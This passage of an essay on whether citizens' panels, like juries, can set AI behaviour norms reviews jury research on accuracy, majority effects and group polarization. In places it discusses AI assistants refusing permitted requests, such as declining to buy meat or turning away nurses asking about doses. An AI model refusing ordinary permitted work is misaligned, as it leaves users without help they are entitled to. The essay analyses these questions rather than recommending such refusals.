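But people may not know their own threshold. In a 1971 survey that Eisenberg and colleagues cite, 106 judges put "beyond reasonable doubt" at 89 per cent on average, and 25 jurors put it at 79 per cent. These figures imply that a false conviction was about eight times as bad as a false acquittal to judges, and about four times as bad to jurors. Real verdicts suggest instead that jurors have the higher threshold. The sample of jurors was tiny, but the contradiction is a reason to be careful about asking panel members for abstract thresholds instead of giving them cases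 to decide.

An AI developer sets a similar threshold when it decides how suspicious a request must be before the model refuses. A panel and the developer's safety team could agree that one in a thousand people who ask about a certain poison intends harm, and still disagree about whether the model should answer. A study that scored the panel by its agreement with the safety team would count the disagreement as an error by the panel, even though the panel had the facts right.

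### How jurors treat experts

Most of the research contradicts critics' long-standing worry that jurors are in awe of experts and simply adopt their opinions. In *Empirical analysis of juries in tort cases*, a review of research on injury claims and similar lawsuits, Diamond and Salerno describe jurors as active problem-solvers who usually have reasonable strategies for handling conflicting evidence, although these strategies occasionally mislead them.

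Both could be true, because a juror who cannot follow the chemistry can still ask who is paying the expert, whether the testimony fits the other evidence and why another expert disagrees. These questions will expose some bad testimony, but not the error of an independent, consistent witness whose laboratory used the wrong test.

Jurors can therefore be sceptical of experts without being able to evaluate their methods, and the evidence on that ability is less favourable. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, juries, judges and lawyers are all poor at judging the quality of expert evidence. Cross-examination and testimony from an opposing expert only sometimes help jurors see flaws. Valerie Hans, one of Eisenberg's co-authors, also treats difficulty with scientific evidence as a problem for both judges and jurors. They share this weakness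 because courts call experts on subjects that nobody deciding the case knows well enough.

Panels on AI would rely heavily on experts, many of whom work for the companies whose products are under discussion. Jury research suggests that ordinary people would notice this conflict of interest and discount what those experts said, but it gives much less reason to think they would notice if a safety test measured the wrong thing.

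### Why agreement with judges is weak evidence of accuracy

A judge and jury can agree because both are right, because both are wrong, or by chance. In Kalven and Zeisel's trials, leaving out hung juries, juries convicted in about 68 per cent of cases and judges would have convicted in about 84 per cent. If each had decided at random at those rates, they would still have agreed 62 per cent of the time.

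Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, corrects for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa equals 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Excluding hung juries, agreement was 80 per cent in the 1950s (kappa 0.47) and 77 per cent in the replication (kappa 0.38). By a common rule of thumb, these kappas indicate only fair to poor agreement.

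Spencer also worked out what agreement implies about accuracy. Suppose that judge and jury are each right with probability p and that their mistakes are unrelated. They agree if both are right, which has probability p², or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)²:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

For the 77 per cent in the replication, this gives an accuracy of p = 0.87, so about one verdict in eight would be wrong. For the 1950s trials, it gives p = 0.89. For the replication, p = 0.13 fits the equation equally well, and we can reject it only because we know from other sources that juries are usually right.

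Even 87 per cent is probably too high an estimate of jury accuracy. Judge and jury hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar can fool them both, and shared mistakes raise agreement without raising accuracy. Spencer also thinks judges are probably a little more accurate than juries on average, which would make jury accuracy lower still.

A more detailed model, which relies on stronger assumptions, estimates that juries in the replication convicted 25 per cent of the defendants who were not guilty and acquitted 14 per cent of those who were guilty. About one conviction in ten would then be wrong. The model also suggests that judges made slightly fewer mistakes overall but were more likely than juries to convict an innocent person. These estimates are uncertain, and Spencer cautions that the four courts were not a random sample.

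Comparing a citizens' panel with a company's own experts would have the same weakness. If both had read a briefing that left out an important risk, they could agree completely and both be wrong.

### What is the right answer about an AI's behaviour?

Spencer could estimate the accuracy of verdicts because each defendant was either guilty or not, even if no one ever found out which. Many questions about AI behaviour have no answer of this kind.

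In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) analysed the criteria that participants in OpenAI's 2025 study wrote for a good reply. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One participant wanted the reply to stick to economics, without moral or religious commentary. Others wanted it to explain the Islamic context or point out the drawbacks for women. More research on Senegal would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what an assistant owes someone who asks a narrow question. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that when preferences are split like this, there may be "no single stable target" for a model to aim at.

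Most behaviour norms also contain a factual claim, and a panel can be wrong about that claim. Suppose members want a model to refuse to answer questions about lethal doses because they believe refusal prevents suicides. Researchers could test whether it does. If refusal drives people to worse sources, the panel has made a mistake by its own standards.

That still leaves the question of how to weigh a life saved against the nurses and worried parents whom the model turns away. No experiment can answer it, but a panel can answer it more or less carefully. We can judge that care partly by whether the members knew the main consequences, would treat similar cases alike, and held to their view after hearing the best case against it. MacCoun similarly argues that a full comparison of judges and juries in court would have to consider community representation, perceived fairness, legitimacy and cost,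 even if we could measure perfectly how well each reasons.

### Why OpenAI's 80 per cent is a different kind of figure

The 80 per cent agreement between OpenAI's participants and its Model Spec Ranker is close to Kalven and Zeisel's 78 per cent, but the figures don't show that the public understands the Spec about as well as juries understand the law.

A judge and jury apply the same law to the same defendant. OpenAI's participants, however, ranked replies by their own preferences, while the ranker was meant to apply the Spec. A participant and the ranker could therefore disagree without either making a mistake, because the participant might have wanted a different rule. OpenAI was trying to find out whether participants did.

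OpenAI also averaged over individuals who had never spoken to each other, whereas Kalven and Zeisel compared a judge with twelve people who had discussed the case and reached a verdict. *CoVal* shows how much averaging can matter. Hitzig and colleagues turned participants' written criteria into a score for each reply, then tested the scores on new replies. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two replies a little over 60 per cent of the time. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings into one, the scores matched its order for about 75 per cent of pairs, because averaging had cancelled out much of the disagreement between people.

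If the 80 per cent figure counts pairs of replies, chance agreement would be 50 per cent and kappa would be 0.6, which is higher than for judges and juries. But OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the replies, and a set with more obviously bad replies would have produced a higher figure. OpenAI can use the figure to find the topics where people dislike its rules, but it doesn't measure whether the people or the rules are right.

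### Do diverse groups find better answers?

One defence of lay panels is that groups of varied people tend to get things right. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that each member decides independently and has the same chance, above one half, of choosing the better of two options. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent.

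Diversity helps a panel meet the independence condition. People with the same education and the same news sources tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them to the panel won't cancel those mistakes out. A varied group may also think of things that a uniform one would miss. A modest example is the one principle that Anthropic took from its 2023 public vote, which concerns accessibility for people with disabilities.

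The theorem also implies that a majority does worse than its members when each is more likely to be wrong than right. If each member is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority of an 11-person panel is right about 25 per cent of the time, and a larger panel does even worse. Whether a panel improves on its members therefore depends on the question. Ordinary people are probably better than chance at telling whether a reply is condescending, but there is no reason to assume they are better than chance at predicting how criminals will exploit a rule.

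*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) raises two further objections. Experts can vote too, so the theorem may favour a panel of moral philosophers just as much as a panel of citizens. The theorem also assumes that one of the options is correct. Many people want the public to choose an AI's values because they doubt that anyone can identify the correct ones, or that correct ones exist, which makes it awkward for them to rely on the theorem.

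This second objection is serious for pure questions of value but weaker for the factual claims inside a norm. It also doesn't address a more modest argument that Steingrüber and Baum discuss, that people generally know what is good for them better than a theorist does. They reply that people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests. That is true, but an expert who has never used a screen reader is also badly placed to decide how a model should describe pictures to blind people.

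### Should the people affected decide, even if they decide badly?

The other defence of panels is that whoever writes an AI's norms has power over the people who use it, so those people should have a say even if experts would have chosen better rules.

Steingrüber and Baum think this argument works best as an argument about coercion. In their example, an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its norms forbid it. The user has to live by a moral standard they don't share, and the people who imposed it cannot prove it is correct. A fair vote might justify the restriction even without such proof.

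This favours a public process over an expert one only if four things are true: an AI's norms can coerce people, the coercion is unjustified, a democratic process can justify it, and experts have no other way to justify or avoid it. Steingrüber and Baum find problems with all four. Someone whose assistant won't buy meat can use another assistant or walk to the shop, so the refusal is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket. It becomes coercive if that assistant is the only practical way to shop. A government could therefore deal with this coercion by making sure people can choose between AIs with different norms.

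This reply is persuasive for users, but norms also affect people who never chose the AI. If a model will write harassing messages, the recipient gains nothing from being able to switch to a stricter model. Competition between developers may even make things worse for the recipient, because the harasser can switch to a more permissive one.

A democratic process also needs rules, such as equal votes, and someone has to justify them before any vote. People who disagree deeply may agree only on norms too vague to control a model, like some of the principles from Anthropic's public vote. If staff then add detail to make those norms usable, they are again deciding for everyone else.

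### Are the methods democratic in name only?

Steingrüber and Baum warn that methods labelled democratic may not be, depending on how organisers get from the public's input to the final norms. They cite the philosophers Schuster and Kilov, who argue that every current proposal fails this test, including training on human ratings and Constitutional AI. Steingrüber and Baum think this criticism is misplaced, because these techniques put norms into a model but leave open who chooses them. A constitution can come from a public vote or a committee of philosophers, and the training works the same way.

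The distinction is correct, but it isn't a defence of the experiments that developers have run, because staff at Anthropic and OpenAI made the final choice of norms. OpenAI concedes that a process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough, because people find those parts harder to interpret. These experiments are better described as consultation, which can be worthwhile but can't support the claim that the public has authorised a rule.

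Random panels are open to criticism even when their decisions count, because forty people may decide for millions, nearly all of whom had no vote. Courts also ask people to accept decisions they had no vote in. According to Marder, almost two thirds of countries use lay people to decide criminal cases, and lay participation can make the law more legitimate and transparent. Other countries have restricted or abolished the practice because they worry about competence and bias.

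Researchers can at least measure whether people accept a decision they dislike, which political scientists call losers' consent. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 181 online workers on proposals such as a higher minimum wage. All of them saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Some could first explore a display of other people's views, with recordings of those people describing their own experiences. Those who used the display rated the decisions as more legitimate and thought better of the people who disagreed with them.

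This is encouraging for panels that publish their members' reasons, but it also shows that an organiser can make a decision feel more legitimate without giving anyone more power. A company could attach the same display to a decision its executives had already made.

### Citizens, experts or companies?

The most ambitious recent case for citizens' assemblies on AI concerns how fast companies should develop it. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that development should slow down. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Tang argue that such statements won't be enough, because each company fears its rivals and the American and Chinese governments fear each other. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to leave and catch a hare when they doubt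 that the others will stay. On this account, the hunters will stay without being forced if they are assured that the others will too.

Landemore and Tang think assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Outside evaluators could do the verifying, but if the companies hire them and set the risk thresholds, no rival government will be reassured. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

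The point about independence also applies to behaviour norms, since a panel that a developer recruits, briefs and can overrule will not convince anyone who already distrusts the developer. This is an initial argument for giving panels binding power. The comparison with a stag hunt is more doubtful, because it assumes that everyone would rather slow down together than win, and a government that expects a decisive advantage from winning may prefer to win. The US and Chinese governments would also both have to trust the assembly, and no jury has had to earn that kind of trust.

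Defenders of expert judgment answer that uncertainty about values calls for more careful reasoning, and that counting votes is a crude way to deal with it. Steingrüber and Baum describe a rule from the philosophers MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, which weighs each moral view by how likely it is to be right and how much would be at stake if it were. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that answering a certain request does a little good, worth 1, and a 30 per cent chance that it is seriously wrong, worth −5. The expected value is 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8, so the model should refuse. A panel split 70 to 30 along the same lines would vote to answer, because an ordinary vote ignores how much is at stake. But somebody has to choose the numbers, and experts disagree about those too.

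Companies make a more practical case. OpenAI says its staff have to consider the wider risks that participants could not see, and whether the model can reliably tell what a user intends. It wants more expert input before it makes consequential changes. It also says that outsiders can examine and question the Model Spec, and that it can revise the document as it learns from real use. These are good reasons for a company to advise a panel and to reject rules it cannot implement, but weaker reasons for it to have the last word on political speech or erotica, where it also has commercial interests.

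Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither experts nor the public may be sufficient alone, and suggest dividing the work. For example, the public could say which considerations matter, while experts add any that are missing or veto particular ones. If a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, public health researchers could estimate whether a refusal would prevent any smoking, and a panel could decide how much that matters compared with an adult's freedom to run a lawful business. The panel's power would depend largely on the veto, because if the AI company could use it without giving reasons, the panel would only be advising.

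## Does discussion change the outcome, or does the first majority win?

Juries usually return the verdict that most members favoured on the first ballot. This pattern, called the majority effect, leaves it unclear what deliberation adds. It is also a problem for using a small panel to settle a norm for an AI, because the panel's starting majority depends on who happened to be drawn.

### How researchers found the majority effect

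Kalven and Zeisel reconstructed first ballots from their interviews with jurors and found that the initial majority's choice became the verdict more than 90 per cent of the time. Devine and colleagues report that later field studies and many mock-jury experiments produced about the same figure.

In *Measuring Fairness*, Edwards (2026) combined 29 studies of real and mock juries to help appeal courts estimate whether an error at trial changed the verdict. The studies covered 2,303 deliberations that ended in a verdict. A statistical model given only the share of jurors who first favoured guilt classified 88.6 per cent of the verdicts correctly. Always guessing the more common verdict would have been right about 57 per cent of the time.

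In one of the data sets Edwards used, members of the same jury sometimes remembered different first-ballot tallies. Jurors who know how a case ended may also misremember how divided they were at the start. Mock-jury researchers can avoid this by recording each person's view before discussion begins.

### From starting splits to verdicts

The 90 per cent figure averages over juries that began almost unanimous and juries that began nearly even. A social decision scheme separates them, because it gives the probability of each outcome for each starting split. Devine and colleagues built one by counting how juries in about two dozen studies ended. These are their counts for juries of twelve:

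| First preferences (guilty–not guilty) | Juries | Convicted | Acquitted | Hung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–0 | 86 | 84 | 0 | 2 |
| 11–1 | 25 | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| 10–2 | 17 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| 9–3 | 27 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| 8–4 | 17 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 7–5 | 24 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| 6–6 | 38 | 9 | 15 | 14 |
| 5–7 | 21 | 1 | 14 | 6 |
| 4–8 | 19 | 0 | 13 | 6 |
| 3–9 | 13 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| 2–10 | 14 | 0 | 13 | 1 |
| 1–11 | 12 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
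| 0–12 | 35 | 1 | 34 | 0 |

Some of these rows cover very few juries. Only 24 juries began 7–5 for conviction, and seven of those reached a verdict. Two of the seven convicted. If one more of the 24 had reached a verdict and convicted, the conviction rate would have risen from 29 to 38 per cent.

The 90 per cent figure depends heavily on leaving out hung juries. In the table, 189 juries began with a majority but not unanimity. The majority won in 115 of them and lost in 9, and the other 65 hung. The majority therefore won in 93 per cent of the juries that reached a verdict, but in only 61 per cent of all 189. Juries hang much more often in experiments than in real trials, so 61 per cent is probably too low for a courtroom. But a citizens' panel usually has a deadline, as most mock juries do, so it might often finish without an answer if it had to agree unanimously.

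Researchers also test simple rules for predicting a jury's verdict from its starting split. The rule with the most support before 2001 was "two-thirds majority, otherwise acquit", under which a jury that starts 8–4 for conviction will convict and one that starts 7–5 will acquit. The combined data do not fit this rule well, since only five of the 17 juries that started 8–4 convicted. Devine and colleagues conclude that a jury will probably convict if ten or more members favour guilt at the start and probably acquit if seven or fewer do, while at eight or nine either verdict is about equally likely. Edwards, who added several studies of real juries, estimates that the chances are even at seven.

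### Why acquittal has an advantage

The table shows the leniency asymmetry, the advantage that factions for acquittal have over equally large factions for conviction. Of its 27 juries that began 9–3 for conviction, 11 convicted, while 12 of the 13 that began 9–3 for acquittal acquitted. Six-person juries, for which there are far more data, follow the same pattern. Of the 365 that began 4–2 for conviction, 45 per cent convicted, while 79 per cent of the 344 that began 4–2 for acquittal acquitted.

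MacCoun and Kerr measured the asymmetry in 1988 by combining 12 studies. Two-thirds majorities for acquittal won 94 per cent of the time, while two-thirds majorities for conviction won 67 per cent of the time. The 67 per cent is a rough average, because the rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across the studies, compared with 91 to 100 per cent for acquittal.

The asymmetry is weaker in real juries, but Kerr and MacCoun point out that its complete absence would raise doubts about whether jurors apply the standard of proof. The law requires jurors to acquit if they have a reasonable doubt, so someone arguing for acquittal only has to create one, while someone arguing for conviction has to remove them all. Some apparent victories for a stubborn minority may therefore happen because jurors are following their instructions.

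### Pressure, arguments or momentum?

The majority effect doesn't show why people change their votes. Outnumbered jurors might give in because holding out is unpleasant, or they might be persuaded, because a larger faction has more people to think of arguments and so everyone hears more reasons for its verdict. If members of an AI panel were persuaded, their final agreement gives a developer some evidence of how strong the arguments were, but if they gave in, it adds little to the first vote.

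Garold Stasser and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in 1984. They formed mock juries with two-thirds majorities and, in some of them, had two members of the majority argue for the opposite verdict. In a jury of six, this would leave two people arguing for the majority's verdict and four against it. Jurors' opinions moved with the number of arguments for each verdict rather than with the initial split. Devine and colleagues take this as a sign that majorities win by exchanging information rather than by applying pressure. The experiment isn't decisive, because jurors may well count anyone who argues for acquittal as a vote for acquittal, in which case the apparent majority changed along with the arguments.

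Other experiments suggest that pressure plays a part. Jurors are more likely to switch if they vote after several people in a row from the other side. In a 1986 study by Sarah Tanford and Steven Penrod, mock juries decided three charges in turn, and taking the content of the discussion into account improved predictions most for the first charge. Devine and colleagues infer that arguments may influence early votes, while faction size mainly determines later ones. Snohomish County's assembly had more than 50 proposals to consider, and a panel with that many might argue carefully about the first few and then split into the same factions on the rest.

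Kerr (1981), in *Social transition schemes*, estimated the chance that a jury would move from one split to the next, such as from 7–5 to 8–4, instead of predicting the verdict directly from the first vote. Movement was slow at first, sped up as the jury neared agreement and rarely reversed. The first switch predicted the verdict better than the first ballot did, which is why researchers speak of momentum. But Kerr reported no model that used both, so it is unclear how much the switch adds to what the ballot predicts.

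Momentum could come from pressure or persuasion. Each switch leaves the remaining dissenters more isolated, but the first juror to switch may have been swayed by an argument that will soon convince others. A 1976 experiment offers some evidence of pressure. Mock juries that voted publicly changed slowly at first and then faster, while those that voted privately changed quickly at first and then slowed. If good arguments alone caused the acceleration, voting privately should not have reversed the pattern.

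### The case that deliberation matters

Jessica Salerno and Shari Diamond, who reviewed the research on tort juries, challenge the view that deliberation hardly matters. Jurors may have talked about the case before their first ballot, so discussion may have helped create the majority that later wins.

The timing of first ballots partly supports this objection. In a 1983 mock-jury study by Reid Hastie and colleagues, 28 per cent of juries voted as soon as they sat down, 35 per cent waited until they had discussed the evidence at length, and the rest mixed the two approaches. Edwards says that juries typically take their first poll 20 to 45 minutes into deliberation, before discussing the trial in any substance, but a typical mock jury gets about that long for its whole deliberation. The objection therefore weakens Kalven and Zeisel's result more than the results of experiments that record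 opinions before anyone speaks.

The first majority can also win because the evidence is strong, without anyone pressuring the minority. If a security camera clearly filmed the defendant committing the crime, most jurors will favour conviction at the start, and the others will probably agree once someone points out what they missed.

Tatsuya Kameda and Shinkichi Sugimori found more direct support by keeping the starting split the same and changing the discussion. They formed six-person mock juries divided 4–2 over a death sentence. Half of the juries stayed together as six, and these usually chose death. The other half first split into two groups of three, with both minority members in the same group, where they outnumbered the third person. After the six came back together, these juries never chose death and usually failed to agree. The way organisers of citizens' assemblies divide members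 into small groups could therefore affect whether a minority view survives, even if the organisers never mention the issue.

Discussion can be useful even when it doesn't change the majority's choice. *A Jury of One*, a study of opinion formation and conformity among jurors, argues that jurors' decisions fit the evidence better when they debate different understandings of it and correct one another's errors. Devine and colleagues also find that juries are fairly good at spotting members' factual mistakes. Initial majorities do sometimes lose, in thousands of American trials a year.

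A panel that writes norms also has more freedom than a jury, which must choose between a few fixed verdicts. Suppose seven of twelve members want a chatbot to remember past conversations and five do not. They could agree to allow this if the chatbot tells the user, as many participants in Meta's forum did. The first ballot would have predicted that the seven would win, but not the condition that made their proposal acceptable to the others.

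### How often would two panels start on opposite sides?

Even if discussion worked well, chance would still affect who was in the room. Suppose that 60 per cent of the public favours a norm and an organiser draws n people at random. The probability that exactly k of them favour it follows the binomial distribution, which Edwards also uses to model how juries are drawn:

P(k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(n − k)

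Adding up the probabilities for every k above or below half the panel gives these results:

| Panel size | Majority for the norm | Tie | Majority against | Two panels start on opposite sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 66.5% | 17.7% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| 24 | 78.7% | 9.9% | 11.4% | 18.0% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.3% |

For panels of 12, the last column is 2 × 0.665 × 0.158 = 0.21, since either panel could be the one with a majority against. Doubling the panel to 24 reduces this only slightly, partly because fewer panels tie. If a tie meant the norm failed, two panels of 12 would disagree about 45 per cent of the time, two panels of 24 about a third of the time, and two panels of 100 about 5 per cent.

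Increasing the panel's size helps less when public opinion is more evenly divided. With 51 per cent support, two panels of 100 would start with opposite majorities about 41 per cent of the time. But an unlucky draw does less harm then, because at least 49 per cent of the public would support either answer. The more serious problem is that a small panel can easily reject, by chance, a norm with clear but not overwhelming support.

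Organisers often balance panels by age, gender and similar traits, but this reduces the role of chance only as far as those traits predict opinions. In jury research, they predict little. Edwards reports that everything lawyers could learn from juror questionnaires explains about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in jurors' first preferences. Balancing a panel by political views might reduce the role of chance more when the panel is setting a norm about political speech.

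### What discussion does to a close split

The starting majority is not the final result, and close splits are where discussion is least predictable. Edwards models deliberation as a series of rounds. In each round, one juror on each side wavers, and each of the two ends up favouring conviction with probability

p = (k − 1) / (2n) + 1/4

where k is the current number of votes for conviction and n is the size of the jury. If both choose conviction, that side gains a vote, which happens with probability p². If both choose acquittal, it loses one, with probability (1 − p)². Otherwise nothing changes, and the rounds continue until everyone agrees.

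At 7–5 for conviction, p is 0.5, so the majority is as likely to lose a vote as to gain one, and it eventually wins 50 per cent of the time. At 10–2, p is 0.625, so the majority has a 39 per cent chance of gaining a vote and a 14 per cent chance of losing one, and it eventually wins 96 per cent of the time. A jury that starts 6–6 convicts 28 per cent of the time.

The model doesn't assume any particular reason why jurors switch. It also doesn't include how a jury arrived at its current split, so it leaves out the extra momentum that Kerr reported. Even so, its simulated verdicts depend on the first vote in nearly the same way as the verdicts in the 2,303 deliberations.

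Combining these probabilities with the random draw gives an estimate of how often panels would adopt the norm that 60 per cent of the public favours. If its supporters were in the position of jurors arguing for conviction, about 54 per cent of 12-person panels would adopt it, and two panels would reach different decisions about half the time. This calculation assumes that a panel deliberates like a criminal jury and always reaches unanimity. A panel that could amend the norm or decide by majority vote would behave differently. Still, a developer that used one panel of 12 to settle a contested norm would learn very little about what the public wants. It could sensibly use such a panel to draft the norm and collect arguments, then put the draft to a much larger sample.

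### Would "refuse when unsure" work like acquittal?

If the norm's supporters are instead in the position of jurors arguing for acquittal, the same calculation implies that about 82 per cent of panels would adopt it, rather than 54 per cent. Public support is still 60 per cent and the panels are still drawn at random, so only the burden of proof has changed. Edwards built an advantage for acquittal into the model on the basis of earlier studies, so the difference illustrates how much that advantage could matter but is not new evidence that it exists.

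A developer could create such a burden without intending to. For example, a panel might be deciding whether a model should explain which cleaning products produce toxic gas when mixed. If the developer tells the panel to "refuse when unsure", members who favour refusal need only raise a doubt about safety, while members who favour answering have to remove it. Telling the panel to "answer unless harm is likely" reverses the burden.

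Jury experiments partly support the idea that instructions like these would matter. Edwards cites MacCoun and Kerr's finding that acquittal is more favoured under the reasonable-doubt standard. But a similar shift can appear without that standard. In *Majority and minority influence*, Hutson-Comeaux had six-person mock juries, initially split 4–2, deliberate on a civil lawsuit, where the standard of proof is normally lower. Their verdicts and opinions moved towards "not liable". People may therefore be somewhat reluctant to impose a penalty whatever the instructions are, and it is hard to know whether that reluctance would favour refusing or answering in a decision about an AI.

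Juries don't always drift towards the milder option. Early results from the Capital Jury Project, a large study of death-penalty trials, suggested that juries without an initial consensus may choose death more often than life in prison, because undecided jurors more often choose death.

In a criminal trial, the law establishes which mistake is worse, but members of an AI panel might disagree about that. Explaining the cleaning products could help someone make a poison, but refusing could endanger a person who has just mixed them and feels dizzy. A default of "refuse when unsure" might therefore sway only the members who already consider refusal the safe choice. Researchers could test this by giving comparable panels the same request and starting split, but opposite defaults. If the defaults changed the results as much as the burden of proof does in the model, a developer that chose the default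 would have more influence over the norm than most panel members.

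## Does discussion make panels more extreme?

Discussion can push a group further in the direction its members already leaned, an effect psychologists call group polarization. For example, ten people who mildly favour letting a chatbot give medical advice might strongly favour it after an hour's conversation, while ten who were mildly opposed might end up strongly against it. In politics, "polarization" usually means two camps moving apart, but a group can polarize in the psychologists' sense while its members come to agree with each other more.

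Researchers have found large shifts of this kind in mock juries and almost none in moderated public forums.

### Why groups move

Experiments beginning in 1961 found that groups often took more risks after discussion than their members would have taken alone. Until then, most people had assumed that committees compromise and avoid risks. Later experiments found that groups whose members started out cautious became more cautious after discussion. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman review this research in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?* and give examples of similar shifts on other subjects. In one experiment, French participants became more critical of the United States after discussing its economic aid.

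One explanation is that members pool their arguments. Suppose the members of a panel know, between them, seven arguments for refusing a request and three for answering it, but each person has thought of only two for refusing and one for answering. After the discussion, everyone has heard all ten, and the case for refusing looks stronger than it did to anyone at the start. If this explanation is right, a group should move back when someone offers persuasive new arguments for the other side, and there is evidence that this happens.

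Another explanation is social comparison. People like to think they have a little more of whatever quality the group admires, such as courage or concern for victims, than its other members. Someone who learns that the others are just as concerned has to take a stronger position to stay ahead. This differs from conformity, which would pull members towards the middle of the group. In experiments, people have shifted after learning what others think, without any discussion.

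Both explanations have strong experimental support, but they have different implications for whether discussion improves a panel's view. Members can learn from each other's arguments, although one-sided arguments may mislead them, whereas social comparison gives them no new information about the question. Neither process makes every group more extreme, and groups drawn equally from two opposing camps tend to move towards the middle.

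Discussion may also raise money awards because, as Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) suggest in *Deliberating about Dollars*, arguments for higher awards are more persuasive than arguments for lower ones. They call this a "rhetorical asymmetry". Jurors can argue for a large award by saying that the company would barely notice a small one, but to argue for a small award they have to defend going easy on a company that hurt someone. This would push awards up even in groups that began without a clear leaning.

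### The experiment with 509 juries

Both papers report the same experiment on punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensating the victim. A survey firm recruited and paid 3,048 jury-eligible people in Phoenix, Arizona. The researchers randomly assigned them to 509 juries, nearly all with six members.

Each jury considered one of fifteen personal injury cases. In one, a five-year-old swallowed most of a bottle of allergy pills because its "childproof" cap was faulty, and the manufacturer had chosen to ignore federal rules on safety caps. Participants read the case and watched a video of an actor reading it. Every victim had already won $200,000 in compensation, and every defendant was a company with annual profits of $100 million to $200 million, so these facts could not explain differences between awards.

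Before any discussion, each person privately wrote down either a dollar award or a rating of how much punishment the company deserved, from 0 (none) to 8 (extremely severe). The jury then had 30 minutes to reach a unanimous answer. Afterwards, members repeated these steps for the same case using the other measure. The order of the two measures made no significant difference. Of the 509 juries, 91 per cent agreed on a rating and 82 per cent on an award. The main analysis covers the 401 that agreed on both.

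| Cases, grouped by size of award | Typical individual award | Typical jury award | Average individual rating | Average jury rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five highest | $750,000 | $3,700,000 | 5.06 | 5.36 |
| Middle five | $380,000 | $800,000 | 4.41 | 4.81 |
| Five lowest | $25,000 | $30,000 | 1.84 | 1.54 |

The typical awards are averages of the median award in each case. The ratings show ordinary group polarization. In 14 of the 15 cases, discussion moved the average rating toward the nearer end of the scale, making juries harsher than individuals in serious cases and more lenient in mild ones.

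The dollar awards rose in serious cases but hardly fell in mild ones. Schkade and colleagues point out that an award cannot go below zero, and the median individual had already chosen zero in three of the cases. But something else may also push awards up. In a lawsuit over a baldness cure that damaged a man's skin, the average rating fell from 2.71 to 2.48 after discussion, while the median award rose from $75,000 to $100,000. The difference is small, but rhetorical asymmetry, the advantage held by people arguing for higher awards, explains it better than polarization does.

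### How a severity shift works

A severity shift occurs when a jury awards more than the median of the amounts its members favoured before discussion. Suppose six jurors privately favour $0, $100,000, $400,000, $600,000, $1 million and $3 million. The median is $500,000, halfway between the third and fourth amounts. If the jury awards $1.5 million, the severity shift is $1 million.

Averaging could explain some of that shift. The juror who wants $3 million raises the mean to $850,000, so a jury that just averaged its members' figures would exceed the median even if nobody had become harsher. But averaging cannot explain why, in 21 per cent of cases, the jury's verdict was at least as high as the highest amount any member had favoured beforehand, which in the example would mean $3 million or more. When members' average punishment rating was 7 or above, every jury's award matched or exceeded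 the highest amount any of its members had favoured.

*Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences* (Diamond and Casper, 1992) had already described an "inflation effect" of deliberation on damages. According to Schkade and colleagues, awards in that study were 26 per cent above the mean individual award, an increase that averaging could not have produced either.

### Why the awards became more spread out

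Discussion made awards less predictable. The standard deviation of jury awards was about $14.1 million, compared with $2.7 million for the median individual awards of the same juries' members. In the allergy pill case, the middle 80 per cent of awards ranged from $50,000 to $10 million for individuals and from $1 million to $50 million for juries. The standard deviation of ratings rose much less, from 2.00 for individuals to 2.37 for juries.

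Schkade and colleagues conclude that most of the extra spread came from higher awards. On a scale with no upper limit, people's answers usually vary more as the average rises. This relationship was essentially the same for juries as for individuals, which suggests that discussion raised the juries' awards without adding much randomness.

The dollar scale also gives jurors no reference points. Psychologists see the same problem when they ask people to put a number on the loudness of a sound without giving them a standard sound for comparison. Two people who hear the sound identically may write 10 and 500. Among juries that chose the same rating, 4 out of 8, the middle 80 per cent of awards ran from $200,000 to $5 million, and the highest was $100 million. The researchers' earlier study of individuals had pointed to the same difficulty in turning a moral judgement into dollars.

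The researchers tested how well one jury's answer predicted another's by repeatedly drawing one jury at random for each of the fifteen cases and comparing the resulting sets of verdicts. The correlation between sets was 0.69 for ratings but only 0.24 for awards.

Even so, juries were better than single jurors at telling mild cases from serious ones. Differences between the cases explained 34 per cent of the variation in individual ratings and 53 per cent of the variation in jury ratings. But a jury has six people, and averaging six independent opinions should remove much of the noise without any discussion. If r is the share explained for one person, the share for an average of k people is:

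share = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.34 and k = 6, this comes to 76 per cent, well above the juries' 53 per cent. On this estimate, discussion removed part of the benefit of having six members. Schkade and colleagues note, with some amusement, that their results suggest that forbidding deliberation and taking the mean would make awards more predictable. They do not pursue the idea, because it is foreign to legal tradition and much of the unpredictability would remain.

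### Exxon's money and the critics

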